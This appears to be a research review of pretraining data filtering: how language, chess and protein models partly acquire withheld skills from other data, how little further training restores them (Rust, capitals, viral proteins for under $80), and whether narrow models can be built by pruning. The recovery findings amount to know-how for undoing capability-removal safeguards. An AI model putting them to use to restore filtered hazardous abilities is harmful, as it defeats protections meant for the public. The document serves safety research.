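Marosi and Antal's main example is responding to check in chess. A player whose king is under attack must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. About 7% of positions require this. Marosi and Antal left all these moves in the games the model read, but varied the fraction *f* that counted toward the loss from all to none, masking the rest as Rathi and Radford did. They measured the skill as the probability the model gives to legal replies, divided by its total probability on legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack.

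Longer training and more parameters make a model better at everything, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the missing examples. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models with the same background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld targets. In chess models with 9.7 million parameters, keeping only a tenth of those targets meant that background loss had to fall 0.40 nats further before legal replies reached a 70% share. Removing an equal share of randomly chosen targets caused no delay.

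### A formula for the delay

Their explanation treats the model's prediction as a weighted mixture. The skill's own examples contribute with weight *f*, and the rest of the training contributes with a fixed weight. The skill's own examples never show a move that leaves the king under attack, so all the probability on such moves comes from the rest of the training. As *f* grows, the odds of a legal reply over an unsafe one therefore rise in a straight line:

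$$\text{odds}(f) = f\,\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(0)$$

Two models are enough to fix this line, one trained on all the targets and one trained on none. Marosi and Antal summarise the comparison between them in a number τ, the corpus support:

$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau} = \frac{\text{odds}(0)}{\text{odds}(1)}, \qquad \ln\frac{\text{odds}(f)}{\text{odds}(1)} = \ln\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

If τ is 0.15, the rest of the training adds 15% as much to the skill as the skill's own examples do. The researchers measured a τ of about 0.15 in chess models with a background loss of 2.75 nats, but only about 0.015 in better models with a loss of 1.85 nats. The table applies the formula to both.

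| Targets kept | Odds relative to a fully trained model, τ = 0.15 | Same, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| A tenth | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.015 |

Suppose a fully trained model gives a legal reply 9-to-1 odds, or 90%. With τ at 0.15, a model trained with a tenth of the targets gives it odds of about 2 to 1, or 66%, and one trained with none gives it 54%. Removing every example divides the odds by about 8 early in training and by nearly 70 later. These factors are for a single position; scores pooled over many positions change less.

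With no fitted parameters, the formula predicted the scores of 15 partly trained chess models with a typical error of 0.039 in log odds. The shifts were around 1 for models whose training kept a tenth of the targets. The formula also worked for 7-billion-parameter models whose training kept 30% of the statements of countries' capitals. The typical error was 0.14, less than half the difference between two training runs that started from different random weights. For six other skills, the errors were larger, from 0.26 to 1.7, and Marosi and Antal had to fit parameters for each one. The general pattern of delay therefore has broader support than the exact formula.

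The delay hardly depended on model size. Keeping a tenth of the check targets produced a delay of 0.29 to 0.49 nats in models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. Measurements on web-text models of up to a billion parameters also predicted the delays at 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.058 nats.

### Chess games without a check

Replies to check still appear in the input of a model trained this way, though it is never trained to predict them. To remove that exposure, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on the roughly 9% of games in which no check occurs, then tested those models at the first check of new games.

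| | Games without a check | All games |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies | 65–68% | 68–71% |
| Probability on legal replies | 45–52% | 85–91% |
| Preferred the legal move on both boards of a pair | 65–78% | 93–97% |

The striking result in the first row ignores illegal moves. A model with a general sense of which moves are useful could rank the legal replies well without having learned that a check restricts which replies are legal. Choosing a legal reply at random would match the player's move 29% of the time. The second row shows that the models lack much of the skill, since they put about half of their probability on illegal moves.

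The last row is a better test of whether the models had learned anything about check itself. It uses pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where one move is legal in the first position and the other is legal in the second. A ranking that ignored the board would never be right on both. The smallest model trained without checks was right on both in 65% of pairs, and the largest in 78%. These figures drop to 57% and 72% when each game can appear in only one pair.

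The models probably learned this from the other rules about the king. Players may never expose their own king to attack, even in games without a check. When the researchers removed the training signal from positions where an otherwise legal move would expose the king, τ fell by 63%. Removing the signal from random sets of positions lowered τ by 19% or 33%, roughly in proportion to the number of positions. A thorough filter for check would also have to remove the positions where a move could expose the king, which are part of ordinary chess.

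### The cost of relearning

Marosi and Antal then put the withheld targets back and counted how many tokens the models needed to assign a 60% probability to legal replies. Starting from the most advanced checkpoints, the chess models needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed. One model with 64 million parameters needed about 270,000 tokens, or two training steps, compared with 110 million from scratch.

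These figures exclude 50 preparatory training steps on data that contained none of the withheld targets. The saved checkpoints held only the weights, but the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, also uses running averages of past gradients. The extra steps rebuilt those averages and brought the learning rate back up. Including them raises the figures to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The figures without these steps are more relevant if examples of the skill are scarce, and the figures with them are more relevant if computing time is scarce.

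A well-trained network might learn any new rule quickly. To test this, the researchers scrambled the moves, replacing each correct reply with another according to a fixed code. The scrambled rule was about as hard to learn from scratch as the real one, but learning it from the same checkpoints took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens. In one 9.7-million-parameter model, learning the real rule from the checkpoint took 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch, and learning the scrambled rule took about 10%. General progress thus reduced the tokens needed for even an arbitrary rule about tenfold, and knowledge related to check reduced them by a further factor of about 13.

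Models needed less training to relearn a withheld skill as they improved. To predict how much, Marosi and Antal measured how far the log odds of a model trained with the targets included, and with the same background loss, exceeded the target level. Each additional unit reduced the training needed about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold for molecules. Among withheld models that scored close to the minimum, ranking pairs by their own scores gave the correct order of training needed 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85% for the measure based on the other model. A developer who finds that a filtered model fails every question on a topic therefore has little idea how easily someone could teach it the topic.

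The results still favour filtering over unlearning. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, when both started from the same score. For grammar in web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7. Leaks weaken filtering. Chess models trained on 3% of the targets later needed only a quarter as much training to learn the skill as models trained on none.

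### Rust at 7 billion parameters

In the experiment closest to real data filtering, researchers removed 97% of documents about the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's training text. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same background loss. When the researchers continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text, half of this gap closed after 9.4 million tokens. The unfiltered model, trained from scratch, had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy.

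About 0.22% of that text was Rust, so the 9.4 million tokens included roughly 21,000 Rust tokens. But the filtered model had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter missed. Counting those, it had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy, which is a much smaller saving. Twelve smaller models give cleaner evidence because astronomy, Rust or Chinese was completely removed from their training text. Eleven of them closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain text that a model trained from scratch needed. This share was no lower for larger models.

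The filtered model took longer to recover the ability to write working programs than to recover vocabulary. At the start, 18% of its Rust completions compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model's rate rose to only 20% after 126 million more tokens, and to 37% after 500 million.

### Why filtering can look stronger and be easier to undo

Rathi and Radford found that filtering held larger models back more, but also that undoing it took a smaller share of the training data as models grew. Marosi and Antal's measurements explain how both can be true. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the odds of a legal reply grew fivefold in fully trained chess models and 1.5-fold in models trained without the targets, so the gap between them widened. As the filtered models improved, they also learned more of what they needed to learn the skill once its examples arrived.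 A developer who judges a filter by the gap would conclude that it works better on larger models, even though reversing it takes a smaller share of their training data.

*Deep Ignorance* is harder to fit this account, because its filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens of further training. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of pretraining, whereas the ability to write Rust returned after up to 13%. The amount of training is not a very convincing explanation, since the text in the *Deep Ignorance* attack was all about the withheld topics, while the text that restored Rust was almost all about something else. It seems more likely that the kind of knowledge explains the difference. Rust shares much of its logic with other programming languages, and check in chess follows from how the pieces move, but a particular scientific finding may not follow from anything else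 in the training data.

Country capitals are an intermediate case. Models that had not trained on them later needed between 1.1% and 22% of the original tokens to reach the target, depending on how far general training had progressed. Starting from the earliest checkpoints, they did not reach it within 592 million tokens. A country's capital is an arbitrary fact, but Marosi and Antal removed it from the loss only where it appeared within 128 tokens after the country's name. Those sentences stayed in the model's input, and the model could still train on mentions where the capital came before the country, so this is a weaker test than removing the documents.

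### Protein and genome models

A protein language model treats a protein's chain of amino acids as text and learns to fill in hidden parts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) compared models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with and without viral proteins. Removing viral proteins changed the prediction loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 nats. It raised the loss on viral proteins, and the increase was greater in larger models.

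They also tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the average rank correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models, so the gap widened as it did in chess. On other proteins, the two groups improved almost equally.

Further training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. But larger models needed more tokens to recover, the opposite of Rathi and Radford's trend. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models improved faster per step but had a larger gap to close.

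Some of the disagreement probably comes from how each study defines recovery. Marosi and Antal's chess models had to reach a fixed level, while the protein models had to match an unfiltered model of their own size, a standard that rises with size. Rathi and Radford also used an unfiltered model as the standard, but they reported the training needed for recovery as a share of pretraining. If larger models train on more text, that share can fall even when the number of tokens does not. The protein models all trained on the same amount of data. Their upward trend is also uncertain at the top of the range. The computation needed for recovery rose three- to sixfold from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, but the larger model uses about four times as much computation per token, so the number of tokens may not have risen.

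Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each setting, and their scores measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that further training of genome models can recover some of the knowledge that filtering removed, and that a filtered model's internal representations already contain some of the relevant signal. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proved that removing all information about the withheld data from a model does not by itself guarantee that retraining will be slow.

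### Whether a capable model can be narrow

If a model learns much of a withheld skill from the rest of its training, a developer might instead train it only on the skills they want. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examined whether this is always possible.

The experiment used an artificial task with 64 bits, each 0 or 1. Four switches each select a different group of four bits. When only one switch is on, the network has to determine whether that switch's group contains an odd number of ones. When all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 selected bits together. The answer for the 16 bits follows from the answers for the four groups, so each single-group problem is part of the 16-bit problem.

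Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the parts and the composite task, and 27 of them learned the composite task within two billion examples, most within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it in two billion examples. The composite task depends on 16 bits out of 64. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose those bits, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than guessing. For a group of four bits, there are only about 635,000 choices. A network that has already learned the groups can combine their answers instead of searching for all 16 bits at once.

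So a narrow training set can make a narrow skill harder to learn. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know whether real skills depend on one another so strongly. They note that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text.

Another approach is to train a general network and then prune it, deleting the neurons that matter least to the wanted skill. In networks trained on two composite tasks, this often left both tasks partly intact. After the researchers had pruned as far as they could without losing the first task, a little further training could often bring back some of the second. The outcome varied with the random starting weights. It improved when they first trained on the wanted task with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together:

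$$L_{\text{wanted}} + \lambda \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Here each group *g* contains the weights θ of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the network they examined most closely, they could not recover the second task after this, however many neurons they kept.

Pruning also worked well for making small models. To recognise even digits with 97% accuracy, pruned networks needed fewer neurons or fewer examples than networks trained from scratch or trained to imitate a larger one. Pruning a language model with a billion parameters and retraining it on Python code was also more efficient than the alternatives. But deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons. Michaud and colleagues also did not test what else the pruned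 models could still do, so these two experiments leave open whether pruning makes a model narrower.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on what general ability consists of. If a model is a collection of separate circuits for different tasks, developers should be able to extract the ones they want. If its abilities come from a single algorithm, a narrow model may never match a general one.

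Marosi and Antal tested a small chess model trained on games without a check. It already ranked a legal block above an unsafe move by the same piece 77% of the time. They then trained it on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked. Its probability on legal replies to new knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same change as after training on ordinary moves, so learning to answer knight checks did not help the model block other checks.
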